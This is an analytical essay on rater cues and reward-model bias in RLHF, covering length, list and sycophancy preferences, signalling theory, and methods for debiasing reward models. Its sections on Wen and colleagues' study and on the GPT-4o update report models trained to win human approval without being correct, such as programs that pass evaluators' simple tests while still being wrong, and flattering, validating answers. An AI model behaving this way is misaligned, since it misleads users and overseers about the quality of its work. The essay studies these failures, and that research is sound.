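A list is useful for a recipe or a set of instructions, and a writer who can divide a subject into clear parts has probably understood it. Technical terms are a sign of expertise when mostly specialists use them, so a patient who hears a doctor and a salesman discuss a drug can learn something from which of them uses the terms with ease.

An answer that agrees with the user is as likely to be right as the user is. On a question with two possible answers, if the user is right 80% of the time, an answer that agrees with them is also right 80% of the time. If a common misconception makes the user right only 30% of the time, an answer that agrees with them is probably wrong. The same applies to raters who favour answers that match their own beliefs, which is partly just using their knowledge. Whether an answer praises the user's "insightful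 question" has no such connection to whether it is right.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five cues: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness, and sycophancy, which includes agreement and flattery. The study began with 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a large collection of preference data used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list structure, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

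In natural pairs like these, an answer with a list may also be better in other ways, so the researchers created pairs that differed mainly in one cue. A language model rewrote an answer to amplify the cue, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions were rewritten, the side effects of rewriting were less likely to favour one of them. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue, and the majority decided. Online workers judged the pairs for four of the cues, but judging vagueness required expert knowledge, so the paper's authors judged those pairs themselves. Four reward models trained on Skywork data scored the same pairs.

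| Cue | People chose the amplified version | Reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | about as often as the models | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly less often than people |
| Vagueness | less often than the models | about 61% |

Averaged over the cues, the correlation between a cue's strength and the choice was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Across the reward models and three general-purpose language models also used as judges, the model's choice differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The general-purpose models chose the sycophantic version 75 to 85% of the time.

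### Do people use cues more selectively than reward models?

One interpretation of these results is that people trust a cue only when it comes with substance, while a reward model learns to reward the cue wherever it appears. Suppose raters value expertise and mildly dislike jargon, so that

difference in score = E − 0.5J,

where E and J are one answer's leads in expertise and jargon. Suppose also that in natural pairs each point of jargon comes with 0.8 points of expertise on average. A reward model that can detect jargon but not expertise will learn a weight for jargon of about 0.8 − 0.5, or +0.3. That weight is useful for natural pairs. But rewriting an answer to add jargon doesn't add expertise, so people then mark it down by 0.5 while the model still marks it up by 0.3. If this is right, the raters knew something that the reward model learned only in part.

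The results for jargon fit this account well. People favoured jargon slightly in natural pairs and rejected it about four times out of five when it was added to an otherwise similar answer. (The natural and rewritten pairs had different raters, so this isn't a direct comparison of the same people.)

The other cues are harder to explain as signs of quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people's preference for lists was considerably stronger in the rewritten pairs, when it should have been weaker if people rewarded lists only as a sign of substance. People seem to like lists for their own sake, perhaps because they are easier to read, and the reward models matched this preference closely. Length, sycophancy and vagueness correlated with human choices about equally in natural and rewritten pairs, so there is no sign that people used these cues more selectively.

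An experiment in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) suggests that raters may not be the reason the reward models favoured longer answers. Wu trained reward models on preference data after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of pairs. With half the pairs swapped, the labels contained no information about quality or length, but the models' scores still correlated with length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 when the labels were intact. A reward model that scores longer answers higher is therefore weak evidence that raters preferred them.

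Differences in procedure could also explain some of the gap. Skywork combines several datasets, so its labels come from different people and methods. The workers who judged the rewritten pairs had passed a screening test and had to give a reason for every choice, which probably made them more careful than a rater with a two-minute limit. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that a cue is easier to notice when it is the main difference between two answers.

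The rewriting instruction for length was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which is practically a request for padding. In one example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise grew to several times its length, with phrases like "muscular fortification through resistance training". Someone who rejects such padding may still be right to treat length as a sign of quality when the extra words add real content. The percentages are also rough, because there were only about 90 usable pairs per cue.

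The study gives good evidence that these reward models overvalued jargon and vagueness compared with people, and fairly good evidence that they overvalued length. The evidence that people use cues conditionally is only suggestive, because it comes from one cue out of five.

### A remedy and its results

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, adding artificial examples that break the link between a cue and winning. They took pairs in which neither answer had the cue, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these examples per cue, mixing in some natural examples for lists and jargon.

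| Cue | Change in how often models chose the amplified version | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | −10.0 points | +4.7 points |
| Jargon | −25.8 points | −17.0 points |
| Length | −15.2 points | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 points | +3.8 points |
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points |

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while the average score on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, hardly changed. Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness were clearly larger than chance would produce. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, which the models had not favoured more than people did. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, but the increases are small enough to be due to chance.

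The artificial examples always put the cue on the losing answer, so they train a reward model to penalize the cue rather than ignore it. The experiment measured success by agreement with people about rewritten pairs, so it also doesn't show whether the models lost useful information about natural answers, where jargon may still accompany expertise. RewardBench provides some reassurance, but Bharadwaj and colleagues call it a coarse measure.

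### How would raters learn which cues to trust?

Klein, unlike Kahneman, had studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions quickly. In a joint 2009 article, the two still agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had a real chance to learn those regularities through practice and feedback. Nurses who sense that a premature baby is developing an infection meet both conditions, because the signs are real and the outcome soon becomes clear. People who pick stocks usually don't meet the first condition.

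Rating AI answers may meet the first condition for some cues, such as mismatched citations. It seldom meets the second because raters get little feedback. Without feedback, a rater can get faster over ten thousand comparisons but no better at judging how well each cue predicts quality.

Feedback from other raters is a poor substitute. If a company rewards raters for agreeing with one another, and most of them favour longer answers, each will learn that favouring length is correct. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself, and the feedback he got always confirmed his intuition.

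Raters' confidence isn't a very good guide to whether they are right, either. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true with the help of retrieved passages or AI explanations. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average confidence was above 0.6 even when they were wrong. The time they spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy.

Whatever raters know about cue validity must therefore come mostly from school, work, and years of reading human-written texts. Some of that experience included feedback, as when a cook finds out whether a recipe works, or a patient may find out whether a leaflet was right. Raters did learn something real about those texts, but the radiology results suggest that little of what they learned about length and correctness carries over to the answers they rate. Training a model on raters' choices may weaken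 a cue further.

Experience also differs between communities. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used an automated method to find which features predict choices in several preference datasets. Reddit users preferred informality and jokes, while raters in PRISM and in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset, disliked them. Users of LMArena, a website for comparing models, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A joke may be a sign of a good answer on Reddit and a bad one elsewhere, or the groups may just have different tastes. Either way, a reward model trained on a mixture of these datasets, without labels showing where each pair came from, would learn average preferences that match none of the groups.

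### Labels that may contain no knowledge

The argument for preserving shortcuts assumes that a rater's choice reflects some belief or preference. There is evidence that some choices reflect neither.

Wu tested raters for choice blindness, a failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with the alternative. Fifty online participants compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. On four trials each, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star". Shown the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

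This casts serious doubt on raters' explanations of their choices, and therefore on any attempt to learn about their shortcuts by asking them. It is weaker evidence against the choices themselves, because a person can choose by a valid cue and then forget which answer they chose. Participants saw only one response on the explanation page, so they could easily miss a swap if they had forgotten the unfamiliar text. Some explanations matched the original choice even though the participant reported nothing wrong.

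Wu also found, more worryingly, that participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, barely more than chance. But raters could agree this rarely and still have some ability to recognize the better answer. Two raters who each independently pick the better answer 67% of the time will agree in 56% of cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for labels that reflect no real preference. They call these "non-attitudes", a term from research on opinion surveys, where people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a rater scored exactly the same response at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, because the content gave no reason to prefer any particular score, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, these proportions don't apply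 to preference data as a whole.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. One person gave 100 out of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to essentially the same request in different words. For pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

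That is a large effect, but it doesn't establish that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent, and someone whose ratings are all near the top of the scale has little room to contradict themselves. This might partly explain why the consistent raters saw more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way improves a reward model.

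*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions may also change what paid raters notice and reward, and that shared conditions could push many raters in the same direction. It presents this as a plausible hypothesis to test.

A rater with no opinion still has to choose one of the two answers, and the longer one is an easy choice. Unless longer answers tend to be better for that kind of question, such a label increases the measured preference for length without adding any information about quality.

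## Do the shortcuts stay reliable once a model is trained to satisfy them?

Even if raters are right to favour longer medical answers, a developer could have a strong reason not to train on that preference. The argument has four steps:

1. Length is a cue to quality among human writers, who find it easier to write more when they know more.
2. Raters' choices give length a bonus in the reward model.
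3. Training pushes the policy towards long answers, which it can write without knowing the dose.
4. Long answers therefore become common whether or not the policy knows the subject, and length stops being evidence of knowledge.

Even if the raters judged every pair sensibly, their judgments still mislead the developer, because the policy's later answers differ from the ones the raters compared.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) applies the law to raters, whose approval becomes a less accurate guide to quality once a model is trained to get it. The law doesn't cover which measures fail or how badly, but signalling theory is more specific about this.

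### When does a signal carry information?

The economist Michael Spence asked in 1973 how employers can learn about an ability they cannot see. Suppose an applicant gains B by sending some signal, such as a degree or a carefully written letter. Sending it costs an able applicant c₁ and a less able one c₂. The signal separates the two if

c₁ < B < c₂.

Suppose sending a signal brings an applicant a benefit B of 100, and costs an able applicant 60 and a less able one 150. The able applicant gains 40 by sending it, and the less able one would lose 50. Only able applicants send it, so the employer can trust it, even if the signal has no other use. If a machine cuts both costs to 1, everyone sends it and the employer learns nothing. The signal is informative only if it costs less able applicants more, because if it cost everyone 60, both kinds of applicant would send it, and if it cost everyone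 150, neither would.

During training, the closest thing to a deterrent is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. That penalty depends on how unlikely the starting model was to write a given answer. If it was equally likely to write a long answer with the right dose and one with the wrong dose, both incur the same penalty. The penalty can limit how much the policy's answers change, but it doesn't penalize length less when the answer is correct.

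### What happened to cover letters

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies a market where writing suddenly became easy. On Freelancer.com, workers apply for small coding jobs with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job post, from 0 to 18.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, where prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to favor tailored proposals, because workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote a more tailored one and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Among hired workers, such a rating was about 1.7 percentage points more likely for each extra point on the tailoring scale.

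In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes proposals. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and averaged 155 words instead of 89. In the later data, scores varied more than before, but a hired worker's score no longer predicted a five-star rating. The value employers placed on a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring fell from $26 to $15. In the researchers' simulation of a market with no written signals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

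Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same tool and found that the link between tailoring a letter and being contacted by the employer fell by 52%. The drop appeared within a month and was larger among experienced employers. The link fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it, so workers who wrote their own letters also lost part of the benefit of tailoring. Employers gave about 22% more weight to workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake. The study found no change in overall hiring or job completion in the first months.

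These studies are unusually good evidence about cue validity because Galdin and Silbert could compare the cue with an outcome before and after writing became easy, though they could observe the outcome only for workers whom employers hired. Employers resemble raters here, using tailoring as a cue much as raters use length.

### What training did to length and lists

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained policies on three datasets, then grouped answers from before and after training by length, in bands of 20 tokens. If training had improved the answers in other ways, scores should also have risen within each band.

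| Dataset | Source of preferences | Longer answer preferred | Average length before and after | Share of score gain left at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | human raters | 55.7% | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack | website upvotes | 59.6% | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | generated by a model | 63.1% | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% |

Human raters on WebGPT favoured longer answers only slightly, but almost all of the gain in score came from length. The shares are rough because few WebGPT answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model gave more overlap in length, and the WebGPT share was then 15%.

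The researchers then replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, up to a target. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the other two datasets, length alone did one point better than the learned reward. Any preference the judges had for length can't fully explain these results. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time on WebGPT, although it was longer on average than the answers from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept the policy from padding and pushed it towards more descriptive answers. If so, a moderate reward for length can also make answers somewhat more substantive.

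Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that training greatly amplified slight tendencies in the data. In a Reddit summarisation task, raters had preferred summaries that were slightly longer and copied slightly more from the post. Training doubled both the length of the summaries and the length of the longest copied passage. In a dialogue task, the share of answers in list form rose from about 8% to about 50%, although lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

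Why would such a small preference have such a large effect? Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the policy that best balances score against the penalty. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. If lists earn a bonus b and are otherwise like other answers, then

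odds of a list after training = odds before × e^(b/λ).

Take a bonus of 0.1 points. Between two otherwise equal answers, raters would pick the list 52.5% of the time. If 8% of all answers were lists, they would make up roughly 8.4% of preferred answers and 7.6% of rejected ones, a gap that is easy to miss. But with λ at 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues normally used, the odds multiply by 12, and the share of lists rises from 8% to 51%. With λ at 0.12, it rises to 17%. (These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because Eisenstein and colleagues used other models and settings.)

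Some of this amplification may not come from raters. Wu's reward models favoured length even after training on labels with no information, and Eisenstein and colleagues found no clear preference for lists in their data. Scoring answers with a group of five reward models didn't solve the problem, because all five shared the same tendencies. *UMM-RM* (2025), a later paper on combining reward models, still lists inherited systematic bias as a weakness of using a single one.

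### Approval without correctness

Longer answers are not necessarily worse, so these experiments don't show that training misleads raters. Wen and colleagues tested directly whether it does. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it had chosen correctly. In a second task, students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it.

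In the question task, one of the reward models was trained on votes from LMArena (then called Chatbot Arena), a public leaderboard for models. Wen and colleagues point out that companies use these votes to train, evaluate and advertise their models, though voters may spend only about a minute on each comparison. A developer who tunes a model to rise on such a leaderboard is optimizing for the same kind of votes that this reward model was trained on.

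Training on the Arena-based reward raised evaluators' approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were right. Evaluators accepted 70% of wrong answers, up from 47%. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points, and evaluators accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%.

In the programming task, passing a few simple tests became a less reliable sign of a correct program after training. Evaluators usually wrote a few such tests and accepted a program that passed them, which is sensible when the programmer was trying to solve the whole problem. But Wen and colleagues had rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests available, because this predicted evaluators' verdicts fairly well. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some passed all the evaluator's tests and failed only on harder cases. The evaluators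 had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

However, a review of the code cast serious doubt on the question-answering result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the passage. Since the policy could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, training could improve little except the persuasiveness of the argument. When the reviewers repeated the Arena-based experiment with full passages, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

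They did not rerun the study with human evaluators, and they examined the programming task only briefly. In that task, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that these experiments show how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

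Their criticism seems right, and it makes the third step of the argument more precise. The policy's ability to produce a cue without knowledge does the most harm when the policy can't achieve real quality or gets no reward for it. When the full passage was available, answering correctly was a good way to score well. A medical question judged by raters who can't check the dose is closer to the flawed experiment, because the policy gets little more reward for a correct dose than for a plausible one.

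### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings were a reasonable cue, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no measurement of each change's effect,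 so the episode is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment.

OpenAI's release is better evidence about whether testing detects sycophancy. Before the release, OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. The standard evaluations also looked good, though none specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

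### Could a cue survive training?

Raters may learn to discount a cue that no longer means much. Employers on Freelancer.com began to do so within a month, and participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose the padded version of an answer only a third of the time. But employers see the results when they pay for bad work, while raters seldom learn which answer was right. Discounting also doesn't restore the lost information. It kept employers from overvaluing machine-written letters, but it left them with less evidence about who was able, which hurt workers who had written their own letters. And raters' new scepticism doesn't affect a reward model already trained on their older labels.

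A developer can fix that last problem by having raters compare the new policy's answers and retraining the reward model. This should work well for faults that raters can see, such as a summary twice as long as it needs to be, but less well for faults they can't. If long answers now contain wrong doses as often as short ones do, raters without medical knowledge will still apply what they learned from older texts, and the new labels will repeat the old preference for length. In OpenAI's trial, users judged the new model's own answers and still approved of it. To catch errors like wrong doses, the developer still needs doctors to check a sample of the answers.

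The best theoretical defence of leaving a shortcut in place is that the pressure on it may be mild. In the formula for the trained policy, a bonus for lists multiplies the probabilities of correct and incorrect list answers by the same factor. So if 75% of the starting model's list answers to a question are correct, 75% of the trained policy's are too. Lists become more common without becoming less reliable, and if other answers to the question are correct less often than the lists, overall accuracy improves. In this case the fourth step of the argument fails.

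The defence holds only if the bonus rewards just the presence of a list and training only changes how often the model gives the kinds of answers it already gave. Length is harder to defend because a reward model may keep raising the score as an answer grows. Training can then favour 900-word answers that the starting model almost never wrote and that no rater has compared with anything. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that this is why their groups of reward models failed, since all the models in a group can make the same mistake far from the training data.

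Experiments with limited training give this defence some support. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, WebGPT answers averaged 120 tokens instead of 230, though the simulated judges preferred the answers from ordinary training 55% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a recent reward model, and in the runs without a length penalty its factual accuracy and expressed confidence stayed at their original levels. So ordinary RLHF need not make a model less accurate or make it express more confidence. But neither experiment measured how often the longer of two answers was better before and after training, which a developer would need to know about length.

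### An environment that reacts to the judge

Training changes a policy's answers in response to what raters choose, so a cue that raters rely on can become less valid. The cues in Gigerenzer's studies of German cities don't have this problem. Having a top-league football team is a good cue to a city's size partly because cities don't acquire teams to influence how large people think they are. The take-the-best heuristic can therefore use the cue repeatedly without making it less valid.

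According to ecological rationality, a heuristic is useful when it fits its environment. A rule that raters learned from human writing may therefore fail on answers from a policy trained to satisfy that rule. Anyone who defends raters' preference for longer answers on these grounds has to show that longer answers are still better among the current policy's answers, and has to check again after each round of training.

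By the same reasoning, citations will stay reliable only if raters open the sources. If nobody does, the policy can get the same reward for an invented reference as for a real one.

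## When does removing a cue also remove knowledge?

A developer who thinks a reward model relies too much on length can change the preference data, the training or the finished scores. The usual methods all weaken the link between length and score, but some also lower the scores of long answers that really are better. What a method removes depends on why longer answers got better ratings.

### Four possible roles for length

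Raters could prefer longer answers to medical questions because longer answers are more often right about details that raters can't check, such as the dose. Length is then evidence that the dose is right, although adding words to an answer won't correct a wrong dose.

Length could also cause quality. An answer needs extra words to mention side effects and exceptions, and cutting those words makes it less useful.

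Length might instead influence only the rating, as when a rater scores an answer higher because of 180 words of padding. Some users may also want longer answers regardless of what the extra words contain.

Length can play several of these roles at once. Lamparth and colleagues say it adds to quality directly by making answers more comprehensive, and is also connected with hedging and sycophancy. They call a cue spurious if it adds no information about true quality beyond what the answer's other measured features provide. By this definition, length isn't spurious in the medical example as long as nobody can check the dose. If researchers added a doctor's verdict on the dose to the measured features, length could become spurious without any change in the answers.

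Calling a feature "spurious" can also express a developer's decision. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to features that, by design, should not determine how the trained model behaves. Its analysis assumes that changing such a feature without changing real quality leaves people's preferences the same. This assumption is reasonable for padding nobody cares about, but fails for users who like long answers.

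### Removing everything that goes with length

The simplest way to remove a length cue is to balance the preference data so that the longer answer wins only half of the pairs. Suppose raters have no bias towards length and choose by the content they can read. The longer answer usually has better content, so it wins 70 of every 100 pairs. The developer discards 40 of those 70 pairs at random, which leaves 30 wins for each side.

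When the two answers in a pair had equally good content, raters picked the longer one half the time. The developer kept only three sevenths of the longer answers' wins but all of their losses, so the longer answer now wins 30% of these pairs. A reward model trained on the balanced data learns to mark down longer answers, even though the raters never favoured length for its own sake.

Moya and colleagues derive the same result mathematically. A reward model can give weight to a cue because winning answers have more of it on average, or because it correlates with quality across pairs. Balancing removes the difference in averages but leaves the correlation. When length correlates with quality and winners are no longer than losers on average, their formula gives length a negative weight.

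A developer could instead keep only pairs of equal length. This avoids penalising length but provides no evidence about how to treat it. This filtering may not be enough, since Wu's reward models favoured longer answers even after training on labels that contained no information about length.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, balance the data by reversing some labels. They train a model to prefer reference answers to its own, but about two thirds of its own answers are factually right and differ from the reference mainly in style. A judge model identifies those pairs, and the researchers swap the winner and loser. If two of five pairs differ factually and three don't, each reversed pair gets a weight of 2/3, so the pushes towards the reference style cancel out (2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0) while the push towards the right facts remains.

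The cancellation is exact only at the start of training. If training continued long enough, the model could learn a bias against the reference style, because the reversed labels mark that style as the losing one. The method also needs a judge that can check facts. A developer who had such a judge for medical answers would no longer need to treat length as a sign that an answer gives the right dose.

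Length penalties act on the scores. Lamparth and colleagues used the form

new score = score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100.

With λ at 4, a 400-token answer loses 16 points and a 160-token answer loses 6.4, so the longer one has to be 9.6 points better in other respects to win. The deduction is the same whether the extra tokens describe side effects or repeat the introduction.

A developer can regress length out of the reward model's scores instead of picking λ by hand. This means fitting a straight line to score against length in a sample of answers, then subtracting the slope times the length from each score. The new scores have no linear correlation with length in that sample, whatever caused the original correlation.

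Other methods build a similar condition into training. ODIN, a 2024 method summarised in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), puts two scoring layers, or heads, on one reward model. Together the heads learn to predict raters' choices, but one learns to correlate with length and the other learns not to. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the other.

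Wang and colleagues aim for counterfactual invariance, meaning that an answer would get the same score at any other length. It is hard to produce the same answer at different lengths, so they sort answers into length bands and penalise the reward model if the distribution of scores differs between bands, which is easier to measure. In their causal diagram, an invariant reward model always has the same score distribution in every band, but a model can meet this condition without being invariant.

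The diagram doesn't fit the medical example, where knowledgeable writers produce answers that are both longer and better. In that case, a reward model could give padding no weight and still score longer answers higher on average. Forcing the bands to match would penalise the better answers. Wang and colleagues also test a milder version, which compares the bands separately among winning answers and among losing answers, so longer answers can keep a higher average score if they win more often.

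In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) define the "bias-free" part of an answer as the part that is independent of the cue, and they aim to keep everything else that matters to people. But if the cue is length and accuracy varies with it, this definition treats accuracy as partly spurious, even where the reward model could have recognised accuracy from the text.

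### Removing only the effect of length itself

Rewriting an answer so that only its length or only its content changes separates the two. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, ask how an answer's score would change if it expressed the same content more concisely. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. The researchers rewrite A at B's length, for instance by cutting filler and repetition, and check whether the model now prefers B. They do this several times, and also compare A with rewritten versions of B. If most of the comparisons reverse the model's choice, they conclude that it had relied on length.

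They then retrain the model on pairs in which B beats the shortened A. They also add pairs of equal length in which an answer beats a version of itself with worse content, such as one with details removed or facts replaced.

A good correction for length removes only its direct effect, which is how much length changes the score when content stays the same. An answer that mentions more side effects can still score higher because the reward model can still use that information. If length mattered only because it made room for content, the correction removes nothing useful.

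If length was a sign of the right dose, a reward model that learns to ignore length loses useful evidence. The rewritten pairs correctly show that padding an answer doesn't improve its dose. But a feature can be good evidence of something without causing it, just as having a football team is a sign that a city is large but doesn't make it large.

The new labels in Kim and colleagues' method can also introduce errors. If A had the right dose and B the wrong one, the shortened A still has the right dose, but the new label marks B as better. They assume that the model's preference between two answers of about the same length reflects the quality of their content. That assumption fails when the model can't judge an important part of the content.

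Training on ties teaches the reward model to favor neither answer. Moya, Semendinger and their co-authors add pairs of equally good answers that differ in the spurious feature, and choose each winner at random. If that feature is length and the model scores the longer answer one point higher, it predicts that the longer answer will win 73% of the time, but the true figure is 50%. Its average loss, which training minimizes, is then 0.81, compared with 0.69 if it scored both answers equally. Training therefore moves the two scores closer together.

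The answers in a tie have the same content, so the tie does not directly change the weight the model gives to content. Ordinary preference pairs still train the model to use length, so ties usually reduce the weight of length without removing it. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore pick the ties on which the model's scores differ most. They assume that the developer already has reliable ties.

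Reliable ties are hard to find when quality is hard to see. In a discussion of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong forum post, one participant pointed out that a developer can only match answers on what looks good after careful inspection. The reply was that ties can't improve a model beyond that standard but can still make it rely less on what looks good at a glance. If lay raters call two medical answers equal because they see no mistake in either, the longer one may still be more likely to have the right dose. Making a tie by padding a single answer avoids this error, provided the padding doesn't change the facts.

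### Editing the reward model's activations

A developer can also leave the data alone and edit the reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates a score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, collected short correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model make them more verbose, at an average of 477 words. They averaged the activations for each group and took the difference. This gives a direction p in the space of activations, which they scale to length one. For an answer with activations h, the edited activations are

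h − (p · h)p,

where p · h measures how far h points along p. If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the edited activations are (0, 4).

The edit removes the length direction, a unit vector p, from the activations h in the last layer before the score. The score is a weighted sum of these activations, with weights w, so the edit subtracts (w · p)(p · h) from it. Projection is therefore a kind of length penalty that uses the model's internal measure of length instead of a word count.

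The information lost by removing p depends on how the developer finds p. Fein and colleagues want length to make no difference between equally correct answers, but they don't require long and short answers to score equally in general. Their paired solutions suit that goal, although a verbose rewrite may also explain more. If a developer instead compared naturally long answers with naturally short ones, p would also include other differences between them, such as how much the writers knew.

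In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) discuss the same problem in software that screens job applications. Some professions have many more men than women, so deleting the direction for gender also deletes information about profession. They devised a projection that removes all linear information about gender while preserving the covariance between the activations and profession. But they prove that preserving the covariance makes no difference if a developer retrains the last layer without restricting its weights, because the predictions then depend only on which directions the projection removed.

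A more selective edit might remove less knowledge. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one formatted in Markdown and the other in plain text. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, to find features that responded strongly and consistently to the formatting. Setting ten of these to zero made the reward model less sensitive to formatting. Because the words in each pair were the same, the features should mostly reflect formatting, but a feature can still respond to something else in other answers.

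The table summarises what each method deletes. Balancing, regressing out and decorrelated heads belong in the middle column, and rewritten pairs and ties belong in the right column. Projection can go in either of these, depending on the pairs used to find the direction.

| Role of length | Removing everything that goes with length | Removing only its direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of unseen quality | Deletes the evidence, and some credit for visible quality | Deletes the evidence |
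| Cause of quality | Deletes some credit for the extra content | Keeps credit for content the model can read |
| Influence on the rating alone | Deletes the error, but also credit for quality if longer answers happen to be better | Deletes the error |
| Something users want | Overrules the users | Overrules the users |

The last row matters for lists. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study preferred lists even when a rewrite had added only the list structure, so treating such pairs as ties would remove a preference that users may want the model to satisfy.

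### A worked example

Suppose quality and length both have a variance of 1 across answers, and their correlation is 0.5. A rater reads each answer and gets an impression equal to its quality plus random noise with a variance of 1. The rater also sees the exact length.

The best linear estimate of quality is a × reading + b × length, where the weights solve

2a + 0.5b = 1 and 0.5a + b = 0.5.

The solution is a = 3/7 and b = 2/7, or about 0.43 and 0.29. If all the quantities are normally distributed, a score that has correlation r with quality ranks a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of random pairs correctly.

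| Score | Correlation with quality | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 × reading + 0.29 × length | 0.76 | 77% |
| Reading alone | 0.71 | 75% |
| Combined judgment with length regressed out | 0.57 | 69% |

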